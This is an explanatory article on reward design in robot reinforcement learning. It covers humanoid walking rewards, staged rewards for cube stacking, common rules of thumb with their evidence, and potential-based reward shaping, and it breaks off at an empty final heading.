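The safety terms cover damage that the tracking terms don't. When the Cassie team left out the collision penalty, the robot learned to feel for each stair with its toe before stepping up. Without a separate penalty for stepping near edges, it put its feet close to the edges of stairs and often slipped. These are among the few published tests of what changes when one term is removed from a walking reward.

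For the two humanoids in their study, Sabatini and colleagues add a penalty of 200 for falling. On the H1, perfect tracking earns 2 per step, so the penalty cancels the reward from 100 steps, or two seconds, of perfect tracking. With the discount factor of 0.99 they used with PPO, the robot's future tracking reward is worth at most 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. A fall already forfeits that reward, so the penalty roughly doubles the loss.

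The transfer terms exist because a simulated motor can follow jerky commands that a real one cannot. *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty on changes in the action so that its real four-legged robot would move more smoothly. It also found that rewarding a steady body greatly reduced the gap between simulation and hardware and made the gait look more natural. A steady body therefore serves both transfer and style, and it is also an outcome if the robot carries a camera or a cup of coffee.

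Designers give different reasons for the air-time term. The 2021 paper included it because longer steps look better. Menlo, a humanoid maker, says in *reinforcement learning reward design*, its notes on its own robot, that the term discourages shuffling. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026), about four-legged robots that also use their feet to manipulate objects, applies the term only when the commanded speed is above a threshold, so that it doesn't reward stepping on the spot.

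Half a second in the air is only a crude measure of how good a gait looks. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced hand-written style terms for a humanoid with a learned score. For each type of terrain, the researchers trained a neural network to distinguish recorded reference motion from the robot's own, and rewarded the robot for movements the network could not tell from the recordings. They still wrote the rewards for the task and for safe footing by hand. The footing reward uses the same exponential formula, with the unsupported share of the sole as the error. In simulation, removing the footing reward was one of the two changes that reduced success the most.

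### A humanoid reward with fewer than ten terms

Reward functions for humanoids tend to have more terms than those for four-legged robots. Sabatini and colleagues' tables list 9 weights for the four-legged ANYmal, 13 for the humanoid H1 and 18 for the G1, a humanoid with 37 controlled joints. The G1's table has separate penalties for moving the hips, arms, fingers and torso away from their default positions. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that humanoid rewards often have 20 terms or more, which makes them hard to tune.

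Seo and colleagues, who work at Amazon, added a term only if they found it necessary, and ended up with fewer than ten. Their reward includes:

- tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate, which they describe as the main driver of walking;
- a term that guides the height of the swinging foot;
- a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen;
- penalties for extreme joint positions, a tilted torso, abrupt changes in the action, and feet that cross or point in different directions.

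A trajectory ends if any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. The penalty weights start small and grow as trajectories get longer, which happens as the robot learns to stay up. They start small because an untrained robot thrashes about, and larger penalties would outweigh any reward it got for moving.

Seo and colleagues used almost the same reward to train the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, to walk in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. During training they varied the robots' mass, the friction and the delay before actions took effect, used a mix of flat and rough ground, and pushed the robots every few seconds. They then ran policies on both real robots but gave no success rates for walking on hardware.

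The result shows that a short reward can be enough, but not that it made training fast. Seo and colleagues used improved versions of SAC and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience instead of discarding it. PPO, the usual choice, was much slower on the same tasks and struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. The team also tested changes to parts of the algorithm, such as the discount factor (0.97 helped with walking) and the number of updates per simulation step. They published no tests that removed reward terms one at a time, and did not train the same algorithms on a 20-term reward for comparison. The paper therefore doesn't show which terms the robots needed, or how a longer list would have affected training.

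Seo and colleagues shaped some of the robot's behavior without using the reward. They added mirror-image copies of the robot's experience to the training data, which encouraged a symmetric gait without a symmetry term. They also set the range of each action based on the limits of the joint it controls.

Sabatini and colleagues consider the short reward a drawback of the method because Seo and colleagues engineered it for the task. Their version of SAC matched PPO's reward on seven robots using the older, longer rewards unchanged, though it took more computing time. A long reward therefore does not prevent this kind of algorithm from learning. But they noticed that high reward on the G1 did not always mean natural movement, even though the reward had 18 weights, several of them for posture.

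### A reward in stages

A robot arm stacking one cube on another succeeds only at the end, like the arm with the cup, so designers usually divide such a task into stages and reward progress within each one. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, part of ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, gives a reward of this kind. Distances are in metres, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1.

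| Stage | Condition | Reward per step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | none | 2 × (1 − tanh(5 × distance from gripper to cube)) | 0 to 2 |
| Grasp, lift and carry | the gripper holds the cube | 4 + 1 − tanh(5 × distance from cube to target) | 4 to 5 |
| Release | the cube is on the target | 6 + average of two scores, for an open gripper and a still cube | 6 to 7 |
| Success | the cube is on the target, still and released | 8 | 8 |

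Each stage's reward replaces the previous one. With the gripper 20 cm from the cube, the arm earns 0.48 per step, and at 2 cm it earns 1.80. When it grips the cube, the reward jumps to at least 4. If the cube is then 20 cm from the target, the arm earns 4.24, and if the cube is 2 cm above the target, it earns 4.90. When the cube rests on the target with the gripper still closed around it, the arm earns about 6.75, and letting go raises this to 8.

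Each stage gives a higher reward than the best possible result in the stage before, so even a clumsy grip on the cube earns more than hovering perfectly beside it. Lifting has no separate reward because the target is on top of the other cube, and raising the cube brings it closer to the target. If the arm drags its 4 cm cube along the table until it touches the other one, the reward is 4.72. Lifting the cube straight up from there to the height of the target raises the reward to 4.80.

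The simpler task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* adds the stages together instead of replacing them. The arm must bring a cube to within 2.5 cm of a point and then hold still. The reward is

reach + grasped + grasped × place + placed × still

where "grasped" and "placed" are 1 or 0, and the other terms range from 0 to 1. Success replaces the sum with 5. The multiplications make each stage depend on an earlier one. If the place term did not depend on a grasp, the arm could earn it by nudging the cube along the table. If the stillness term did not depend on placement, an arm that never moved would collect 1 at every step.

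*Text2Reward* (2023) reprints an expert-written reward for lifting a cube from an earlier version of ManiSkill. This reward has an explicit lifting stage. The arm earns up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for a grasp and, only while it holds the cube, up to 1 for height. The reward for success is 2.25, equal to the maximum of the other terms combined. An arm that holds the cube at the right height but isn't quite still therefore earns almost as much as one that succeeds. The stacking reward avoids this by making success worth at least 1 more than any state short of it.

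Designers also differ in what they require before they reward the next stage. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) rewards lifting only while the gripper's pads touch the cube. For comparison, the paper also trains one policy on the whole task and rewards it only for raising the cube higher than before, so the policy cannot earn the reward again by lowering and lifting the cube.

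*FOCUS* (2026) rewards bringing the cube to its goal only when the cube is at a height of at least 4 cm. It does this with two terms of the form exp(−distance/width), one wide (0.3 m) and one narrow (0.05 m). At 30 cm from the goal, the wide term is 0.37 and the narrow one only 0.002. Over the last 2 cm, the wide term rises by 0.06 and the narrow one by 0.33. Together they guide the arm from far away and reward precision near the goal, whereas a single σ cannot do both well for the walking robot.

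Even with the stages in the right order, an arm may earn more by holding the cube than by finishing, as the cup-carrying arm did. The stacking task is limited to 50 steps. Suppose that after 25 steps the arm is holding the cube just above its target, earning 4.90 per step. If it hovers there for the remaining 25 steps, it earns another 122.5. If it hovers for 5 more steps and then succeeds, it earns 184.5, provided the trajectory continues to step 50 with the cube in place. But if the trajectory ends as soon as the arm succeeds, it earns only 32.5, so hovering is the better policy.

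In these stacking and picking rewards, almost all the reward before success is shaping, and there are no terms for torque, jerky motion or collisions. Using the policy on a real arm means handling those in the reward or elsewhere. In *ManiSkill3* (2024), a cube-grasping reward meant for real robots subtracts 2 whenever the gripper touches the table. It has no penalty for large actions because the researchers set limits in the arm's controller that keep its movements safe whatever the policy outputs.

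## Which rules of thumb have emerged, and how well are they supported?

Some common advice on reward design follows from arithmetic, some comes from experiments, and some is only habit. The table lists ten common rules and the main support for each. "Theory" means a proof or a short calculation. "Custom" means that designers follow the rule and report good results, with little or no testing of the rule by itself.

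| Rule | Main support |
|---|---|
| Reward success itself if the learner can reach it | Experiments, including on real robots |
| Start with few terms | Custom |
| Check what each sign does to the length of a trajectory | Theory and experiments |
| Make finishing worth more than any stage before it | Theory |
| Charge for each step, and raise rewards towards the goal | Theory and experiments on small problems |
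| Choose the reward and the discount factor together | Theory and experiments on small problems |
| Keep terms on comparable, bounded scales | Custom, plus one experiment on a related method |
| Use constraints for hard limits | Theory and engineers' experience |
| Introduce penalties gradually | Custom |
| Log every term separately | Custom |

### Reward success itself if the learner can reach it

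Rewarding only success gives the agent no intermediate rewards to maximise at the expense of the goal. This works if the agent succeeds often enough by chance to compare good attempts with bad ones. The robot arms that learned to reach a target with a reward of −1 per step did so because their task was easy. On harder tasks, starting with a skilled policy can produce enough successes to learn from.

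In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), Yu, Huey and colleagues trained a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand on eight tasks, including pinching a cube, screwing in a light bulb and picking a credit card off a shelf. For seven of the tasks, the reward was 10 for success, with small penalties for joint speed and changes in the action. Training and the final evaluation used the same definition of success, such as raising the cube to a height of 20 cm. Only the eighth task, putting a plate in a dish rack, needed more, with 50 for success and a smaller reward for moving the arm back towards its home position.

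The reward could be this short because the team started from policies that imitated people. Human operators recorded 890 demonstrations, between 90 and 170 per task. The team used these to train a base policy that turns random noise and the robot's observations into an action. Different noise produces different actions, all similar to those in the demonstrations. The team then froze the base policy and used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a small second policy, which chooses the noise and slightly corrects the resulting action. The hand therefore explored close to movements that people had made with the real robot, so the reward didn't need terms to guide the fingers to the cube.

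The base policies succeeded in 1.8% of simulated attempts on average, because the simulator varied the conditions widely. But with 4,096 attempts running at once, that rate still gives about 74 successes per round. On four of the tasks the success rate rounded to zero, so exploring around the base policy must also have helped.

Average success on the real robot rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, although each task had only 8 to 24 real trials. When reinforcement learning could change the base policy freely, success reached 61.8% in simulation but only 17.8% on the real robot, worse than the base policy alone. In a ball-pushing task, the hand learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only in the simulator. So the short reward depended on restricting the robot's actions as well as on starting from the base policy.

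The approach fails if the starting policy never produces the movement the task needs. The robot could not learn to pinch a carrot when it started from a policy for grasping cups, but it reached 67% success when it started from a policy for grasping bottles, which sometimes pinched the bottle's neck. Varied demonstrations also helped more than additional clean ones. When the team replaced 40 clean cube grasps with 40 demonstrations of fumbling and recovering, the starting policy did not improve, but success after reinforcement learning rose from 40% to 100%.

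### Start with few terms

Every term in a reward function needs a weight. Trying every combination of three values per weight takes 243 training runs for 5 weights and about 3.5 billion for 20. Someone who adjusts 20 weights by hand tries very few of the possible combinations and has trouble telling which term caused which behaviour.

Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, suggest adding reward terms to stand in for what the simulator leaves out. They think that rewarding a humanoid for tracking the commanded velocity and staying up should in principle be enough to teach it to walk well. But their simulator did not model battery life, hardware damage or the full variety of real ground, so they added terms for energy use, ground contact, foot symmetry and several other things. Their robot completed more than four miles of hiking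 trails, but it had first learned from recorded walking, and they compared training methods rather than reward terms.

Seo's team trained humanoids with fewer than ten reward terms, so a short list can be enough. But neither project shows that a short list works better than a long one, so the rule to keep the list short is based on custom.

A short list of reward terms fails when people care about something that the goal terms don't measure. In *TactileStep*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid pressure-sensing insoles and a reward with about 35 terms so that it would land gently on stairs and platforms. In simulation, removing the terms for stable support reduced the share of the sole touching flat ground from 93% to 75%. A comparison policy with none of the new landing or support terms reached 91%. The soft-landing terms may therefore have caused part of the problem that the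 support terms solved, though the comparison policy also differed in other ways.

### Check what each sign does to the length of a trajectory

If the agent can end a trajectory early, a negative reward at every step encourages it to do so, and a positive reward encourages it to continue. The arm that knocked its cup off the table was escaping a penalty of 1 per step. Similarly, a legged robot that loses 1 per step on a 200-step walk to a door gets a higher total reward by falling over after 10 steps, if a fall ends the trajectory and the penalty for falling is less than 190.

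Positive rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose a robot earns 1 per time step for walking, plus a bonus for every time step it stays upright. Standing still carries no risk of falling but earns only the bonus. The table gives expected returns with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit.

| Bonus per step | Standing still | Walking, with a fall on 1% of steps | Walking, with a fall on 0.1% of steps |
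|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 91 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 182 |
| 5 | 500 | 302 | 546 |

With a bonus of 5, standing still has a higher return than walking clumsily but a lower return than walking well. An agent has to walk clumsily before it can walk well, so it may never learn to walk. In general, standing still has a higher return than walking when the bonus is more than (1 − γ)/(γp) times the reward for walking, where p is the chance of falling at each step.

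Experimental results match the arithmetic. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 in simulation. The robot stood still when the bonus was too large and fell forward when it was too small, presumably earning a little reward for forward speed before the trajectory ended. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, also found that simulated robots learned to stand still for a thousand steps to collect the bonus, and fixed this by subtracting the bonus during training. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour and fix for a simulated humanoid with a bonus of 5.

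Removing the bonus is not always the right fix, because a robot without one may learn to fall forward. Wang and colleagues kept a bonus with a weight of 3, compared with 2 for tracking the commanded speed. They also penalized the robot for failing to move when commanded to walk forward.

The check is unnecessary when the agent can't affect the length of a trajectory, as in the Hungry Thirsty task.

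### Make finishing worth more than any stage before it

Suppose an arm earns r per step for holding a cup, and placing the cup pays G once and ends the trajectory. Placing the cup now is worth G. Holding it for one more step and then placing it is worth r + γG. Placing it now is therefore better only if

G > r / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the discounted value of collecting r forever. With a holding bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for success must exceed 50. For the stacking arm that earned 4.90 per step by hovering above its target, it would have to exceed 490 if success ended the trajectory. Without discounting, no reward for success is large enough, because every step of delay adds r and the full success reward stays available until time runs out. This is why raising the success weight from 10 to 30 didn't stop the cup-carrying arm from waiting.

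Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, proved a more general version for tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. They divide states into goals, obstacles and everything else, which they call background, and require that

obstacle reward < background reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

If reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task, the best policy is never dominated. A policy is dominated if another is at least as likely to have reached the goal by every time step, no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and strictly better on either measure at some step. The designer only needs to know which states are goals and which are obstacles, not how the environment responds to actions.

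Ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough to meet the condition. Zhou's team tested this on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. They drew 1,000 random reward functions that all ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5% of them produced a dominated policy. That share depends on how they sampled the rewards. One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wandering forever then gives a total discounted reward of −9, while stepping into the lava gives −1, so the agent has little reason to avoid the lava, much like the robot that falls over to escape its step penalty.

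The condition becomes unwieldy for tasks with many stages. For more than three groups of states, Zhou and colleagues make every reward zero or negative and require each group's penalty to be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty of the group above it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that gets −1 per step while carrying a cup would need a reward below −100 per step while reaching to grasp it, and below −10,000 per step in the stage before that. The rule also gives no guidance for walking at a commanded speed, because that task has no end point.

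### Charge for each step, and raise rewards towards the goal

Designers can stop the agent from lingering by making every reward before the finish negative, for example with a penalty at each step. This can also speed up learning. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared a reward of +1 at the goal with a penalty of −1 per step, using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. The agent started at one end of a row of 60 positions, and the goal was at the other. Both rewards have the same best policy, but the agent learned faster with the step penalty.

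One reason is that the step penalty separates good actions from bad ones more clearly. At the start of the row, the difference in value between moving towards the goal and moving away from it is 0.0024 under the goal reward and 0.0485 under the step penalty. The larger difference is easier to detect while the agent's estimates are still rough.

The penalty also improves exploration. Q-learning usually starts with every estimate at zero. Under a step penalty, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones, so it keeps trying new ones. With the goal reward, all actions look equal until the agent reaches the goal by chance. Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that learning from the goal reward can take time exponential in the number of states. With the step penalty, the time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

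In experiments by Sowerby and colleagues, rewards for subgoals helped only when they rose towards the goal. The team made every third position along a row a subgoal. When each subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all. When the subgoal rewards increased along the row, it learned faster, because the increase offset the discounting that makes later subgoals count for less. The team also gave every position its own reward. One of these dense rewards worked well, but another, which made the best action barely better than the alternative, did much worse.

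These were small problems in which the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state and action. To calculate the best rewards, the team also needed to know exactly how the environment works and what the agent should do, which robot designers usually don't know. Even with this knowledge, the gain was modest. On the grid with the lava, the agent made 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps with the calculated reward and 83,666 with the standard textbook reward. Zhou's team later reported that agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a plain step penalty, including when the agents used neural networks.

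A step penalty does harm when the robot has a cheap way out, as the robot walking to the door did.

### Choose the reward and the discount factor together

The lingering condition shows how closely the reward function and the discount factor depend on each other. With a holding bonus of 0.5 per step, the reward for success must be more than 5 at a discount factor of 0.9, more than 50 at 0.99, and more than 500 at 0.999. A success reward of 100 is therefore large enough at 0.99 but too small at 0.999. Changing the time step has a similar effect.

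Booth's team found that rankings of rewards barely carried over from one discount factor to another. Sowerby's team looked at how low the discount factor can go before a given reward stops producing the intended policy, a limit they call the reward's subjective discount. A reward with a low subjective discount works even for an agent that looks only a few steps ahead.

To see whether this predicts learning speed, they generated about 10 million random rewards for the lava grid. About 5,000 produced the intended policy, and among those, a low subjective discount was associated with faster learning. But when they calculated rewards for a range of subjective discounts, an intermediate value gave the best results.

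The link is weaker when the agent is rewarded only for success, because there are no smaller rewards to weigh against that one. The discount factor then mainly sets how much the agent prefers quick successes to slow but reliable ones. The team with the multi-fingered hand used the same training settings for all eight tasks. Tuning the reward and the training settings together also risks overfitting the reward to one setting.

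### Keep terms on comparable, bounded scales

If one term is a thousand times larger than the rest after weighting, the agent gains almost nothing by improving the others. The weights in the *TactileStep* reward range from 3 for staying upright to 0.000000125 for joint acceleration, because squared accelerations are very large numbers. Many of its terms also have an upper limit, so that one strange moment in the simulator can't outweigh everything else.

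Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can make an algorithm's updates ten times larger. Mania and colleagues ran into this problem of scale while using a method that nudges the policy in random directions, compares the returns, and moves the policy towards the directions with better returns. As their simulated humanoid improved, small nudges sometimes made it fall early, so returns varied more and more. Without a correction, the updates at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than those at the start. They therefore divided each update by the standard deviation of the returns. If every reward grows tenfold, the differences in returns and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the update stays the same.

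This correction makes the overall scale harmless, but it can't balance one term against another. The designer still has to choose the weights.

Some researchers who work on humanoid robots now handle mismatched reward terms by estimating their returns separately. Algorithms such as PPO train a second network, called the critic, to predict the return from each state. They then make an action more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted. A single critic has to predict the total of all the terms. Some, such as speed tracking, change smoothly at every step, while others, such as a penalty for a hard landing, are usually zero and then suddenly large. Errors in predicting the rare terms can hide small improvements in the smooth ones, and vice versa.

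Wang and colleagues used two critics with the same inputs. One predicts the return from the dense terms, including speed tracking, posture and torque. The other predicts the return from the sparse terms, including hard landings, foot slip and joint limits. For each action, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse than predicted each group's return was. The policy learns from the sum of the two results, with weights of 1.1 and 0.9.

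They also trained a version with a single critic, using the same reward and the same amount of training.

| Terrain | Peak landing force, two critics | Peak landing force, one critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 278 N | 307 N |
| Stairs, going up | 304 N | 403 N |
| Stairs, going down | 321 N | 580 N |
| Platform, stepping up | 311 N | 421 N |
| Platform, stepping down | 311 N | 334 N |

Two critics did better on every terrain, but the results don't include any measure of variation between training runs. In *SSR*, the humanoid project that scores gaits with a learned network, Yu and colleagues used three critics, one each for the task, foot placement and style.

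The rule about comparable scales can conflict with the rule about finishing. *Tiered Reward* guarantees good behaviour with hundredfold steps in reward between stages, so its rewards are far from comparable in scale. Upper limits also have a drawback, because a term that has reached its limit no longer distinguishes a bad result from a terrible one.

### Use constraints for hard limits

An agent will accept a penalty if the behaviour that incurs it earns enough reward. A penalty also affects behaviour that is already safe. Suppose a robot's body can safely tilt by up to 15° and the designer subtracts 0.001 times the square of the tilt in degrees from the reward at each step. Reducing the tilt from 10° to 5° then raises the reward by 0.075 per step, so the robot will give up some walking speed to stand straighter, even though both angles are safe. At 20°, which is over the limit, the penalty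 is only 0.4 per step, so the robot will still lean that far if doing so gains it more than 0.4 in other rewards.

A constrained formulation keeps the limit out of the reward. The algorithm maximises the expected return subject to the condition that some expected cost, such as the time spent beyond 15°, stays below a limit. A common way to solve such a problem is to maximise

return − λ × (cost − limit)

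and let the algorithm adjust λ (lambda), which can't be negative. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises and pushes the policy back towards safety. Once the cost is comfortably below the limit, λ falls to zero. The constraint then contributes nothing to the update, and the policy improves only on the goal. The designer chooses a limit in degrees or newtons, which is easier to justify than a weight.

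Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend constraints after using them to limit how far a walking robot's body could roll and pitch. In their experience, constraints usually perform better than penalties, which need careful weighting, but overly strict constraints limit exploration and slow learning. They base this judgement on several robot projects and report no side-by-side comparison.

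A penalty that starts only near the limit has some of the same benefit. Wang and colleagues add penalties that start only when joint speed passes 90% of its maximum or torque passes 80%. These terms should be zero in normal walking. Past those thresholds, their fixed weights still set how much going further counts against the rest of the reward.

Such constraints apply to averages and take time to learn, so they are a poor way to enforce a limit the robot must never break. Ibarz and colleagues describe grasping robots that check each proposed action against a geometric model and reject any that would take the arm outside the space above the bin. A force sensor stops the arm if it hits something the model doesn't include.

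### Introduce penalties gradually

Penalties that suit a finished gait can discourage an untrained robot from moving, so some designers start with small ones and increase them during training. In the *TactileStep* project, the terms for foot clearance, landing and support started at zero and reached full strength after 5,000 of the 50,000 training iterations. The penalties on torque, joint speed and abrupt actions applied in full from the beginning. Seo's team instead increased its penalties as the robot learned to stay upright for longer.

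Both projects trained robots that walk well, but neither reports training one without the gradual increase, so the rule is based on common practice. The tokamak researchers found that gradual change did not help on their easier task. A schedule also adds settings to choose, such as when the change starts, how fast it happens and which terms it affects.

### Log every term separately

The total return can rise while a robot gets worse at its task. Suppose a walking robot's return rises from 600 to 700. If its tracking reward fell from 900 to 750 while its penalties shrank from 300 to 50, the robot is probably learning to move less. Because the total still rises steadily, the problem is visible only when the tracking reward and penalties are plotted separately, which reveals it within minutes.

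It helps to log each term before weighting as well as after. On a schedule like *TactileStep*'s, a penalty's contribution grows tenfold between iterations 500 and 5,000 even if the robot's landings don't change. The unweighted value shows whether the landings are getting softer.

Logging each reward term separately takes little effort and is common, and the case for it is mostly common sense. But the logs can't reveal a problem that none of the terms measures. In the dish-rack task, the team with the multi-fingered hand also tried an older training method that penalises departures from the demonstrations. In simulation, the robot learned to push the rack until the success condition held, without putting the plate in it. The simulator recorded a success rate of 67.5%, but on the real robot the policy failed in all 20 trials.

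## Can an expert add hints without changing the goal?

The standard cautionary example about hints is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

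The smallest version of this circle is one step forward and one step back. Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal and moves 1 metre per step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the trajectory, and the designer adds a hint of +1 for each step that brings the bicycle closer. Each two-step circle then earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, riding straight to the goal has a return of 18.7, while going back and forth forever has a return of 50.3.

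Current algorithms fail this way too. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents this kind of bonus for approaching the exit of a small grid. The agents didn't learn the task in any of the 20 training runs, and the finished policies looped in nearly every trajectory.

### Charging for lost progress

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how. The designer writes a potential function Φ (phi), which gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a shaping reward of

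F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its return.

Over a whole trajectory, nearly all of this cancels. In a trajectory of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) on the first step,
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) on the second,
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) on the third.

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving a total of γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) (a telescoping sum). For a trajectory of N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took.

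If the potential is zero where the trajectory ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence that number, because the starting state is fixed before it acts. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The best policy is still best, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards.

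For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, a one-metre step forward earns 1, a step back loses 1, and the loop earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a start 10 metres from the goal, the step forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 and the step back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. After discounting the second step, the first loop earns about 0.2, and looping forever earns a discounted total of exactly 10. Riding to the goal earns the same total in shaping reward, plus the reward for arriving.

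| Reward | Return for riding to the goal | Return for looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.1 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step closer | 18.7 | 50.3 |
| Goal, plus potential-based shaping | 19.1 | 10.0 |

In the first and last rows, riding to the goal is better by the same 9.1.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the best policy, because the agent's actions influence where the trajectory ends. Suppose an arm carries a cup almost to the shelf and drops it, which ends the trajectory. If the final state has a high potential, the arm keeps most of the extra reward it earned for progress. Setting the final potential to zero cancels that reward at the last step.

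*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of zero and γ is 0.99, it receives 990 for reaching the worse final state and 109.9 for reaching the better one. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step, as proposed earlier, doesn't work because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials.

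The same rule applies when a time limit stops the trajectory. Designers can easily miss this case because a robot that runs out of time may be in an ordinary state with a potential well above zero.

### The same best policy, but not the same learning

The theorem is about which policy is best. It doesn't imply that an agent will find that policy sooner, or at all within the available training time.

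Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the two claims separately. Their agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to reach an exit, passing through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ended the trajectory with no reward. Each agent saw only a square of the grid, seven or five cells across, and learned with PPO. One potential used the straight-line distance to the exit, and another used the length of the shortest walkable path. The theorem applies to both. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per condition.

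| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 view | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 view | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 view | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 view | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, agents without shaping failed mainly because they never found the gap. The shortest-path potential helped a lot because the shortest path leads through the gap, while the straight line often points at the lava. In the wall task, agents learned well without shaping. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the shortest-path potential, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

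Shaping also led more agents into the lava early in training. With the larger view, 53% of trajectories in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends and zero at the end, so any ending brings an immediate shaping reward. Halfway to the exit, stepping into the lava earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a full trajectory add up to the same total whether it ends in the lava or at the exit, but the agents had to learn this, and they died often while doing so. On a real robot, such early mistakes could be expensive even if the final policy is the right one.

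The ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state. The best actions in every state would then have a value of zero, and all other actions would have negative values. Designers rarely know those returns, but they can estimate them. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the best return from each state.

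Even an ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the algorithm. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave Q-learning the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When the algorithm's estimates started at zero, it quickly found short routes. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on the best route after 100,000 steps.

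The starting estimates matter because potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding the potential to those estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. Sutton and Barto advised putting the designer's knowledge into the initial value function, and potential-based shaping does this through the reward.

Müller and Kudenko also show that small improvements can earn a negative shaping reward. Suppose an arm takes six seconds to place a cup, at 50 actions per second, and the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1, or by 1/300 per action. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward turns negative once the potential passes 0.33, although the arm is still making progress. Standing still would earn even less, so the two actions are ranked correctly. But if the algorithm's estimates start at zero, the negative reward pushes it to try other actions, as a step penalty does.

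Adding a suitable constant to the potential can correct this without changing which states it favours. In one of Müller and Kudenko's tests, a car had to build up speed to climb out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. Agents learned the best policies when the constant offset that penalty. But the potential must still be zero at the end, so a large constant produces a large reward or penalty on the last step. On one grid, some agents learned to head for the place where time had run out before.

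### Hints with a minimum standard

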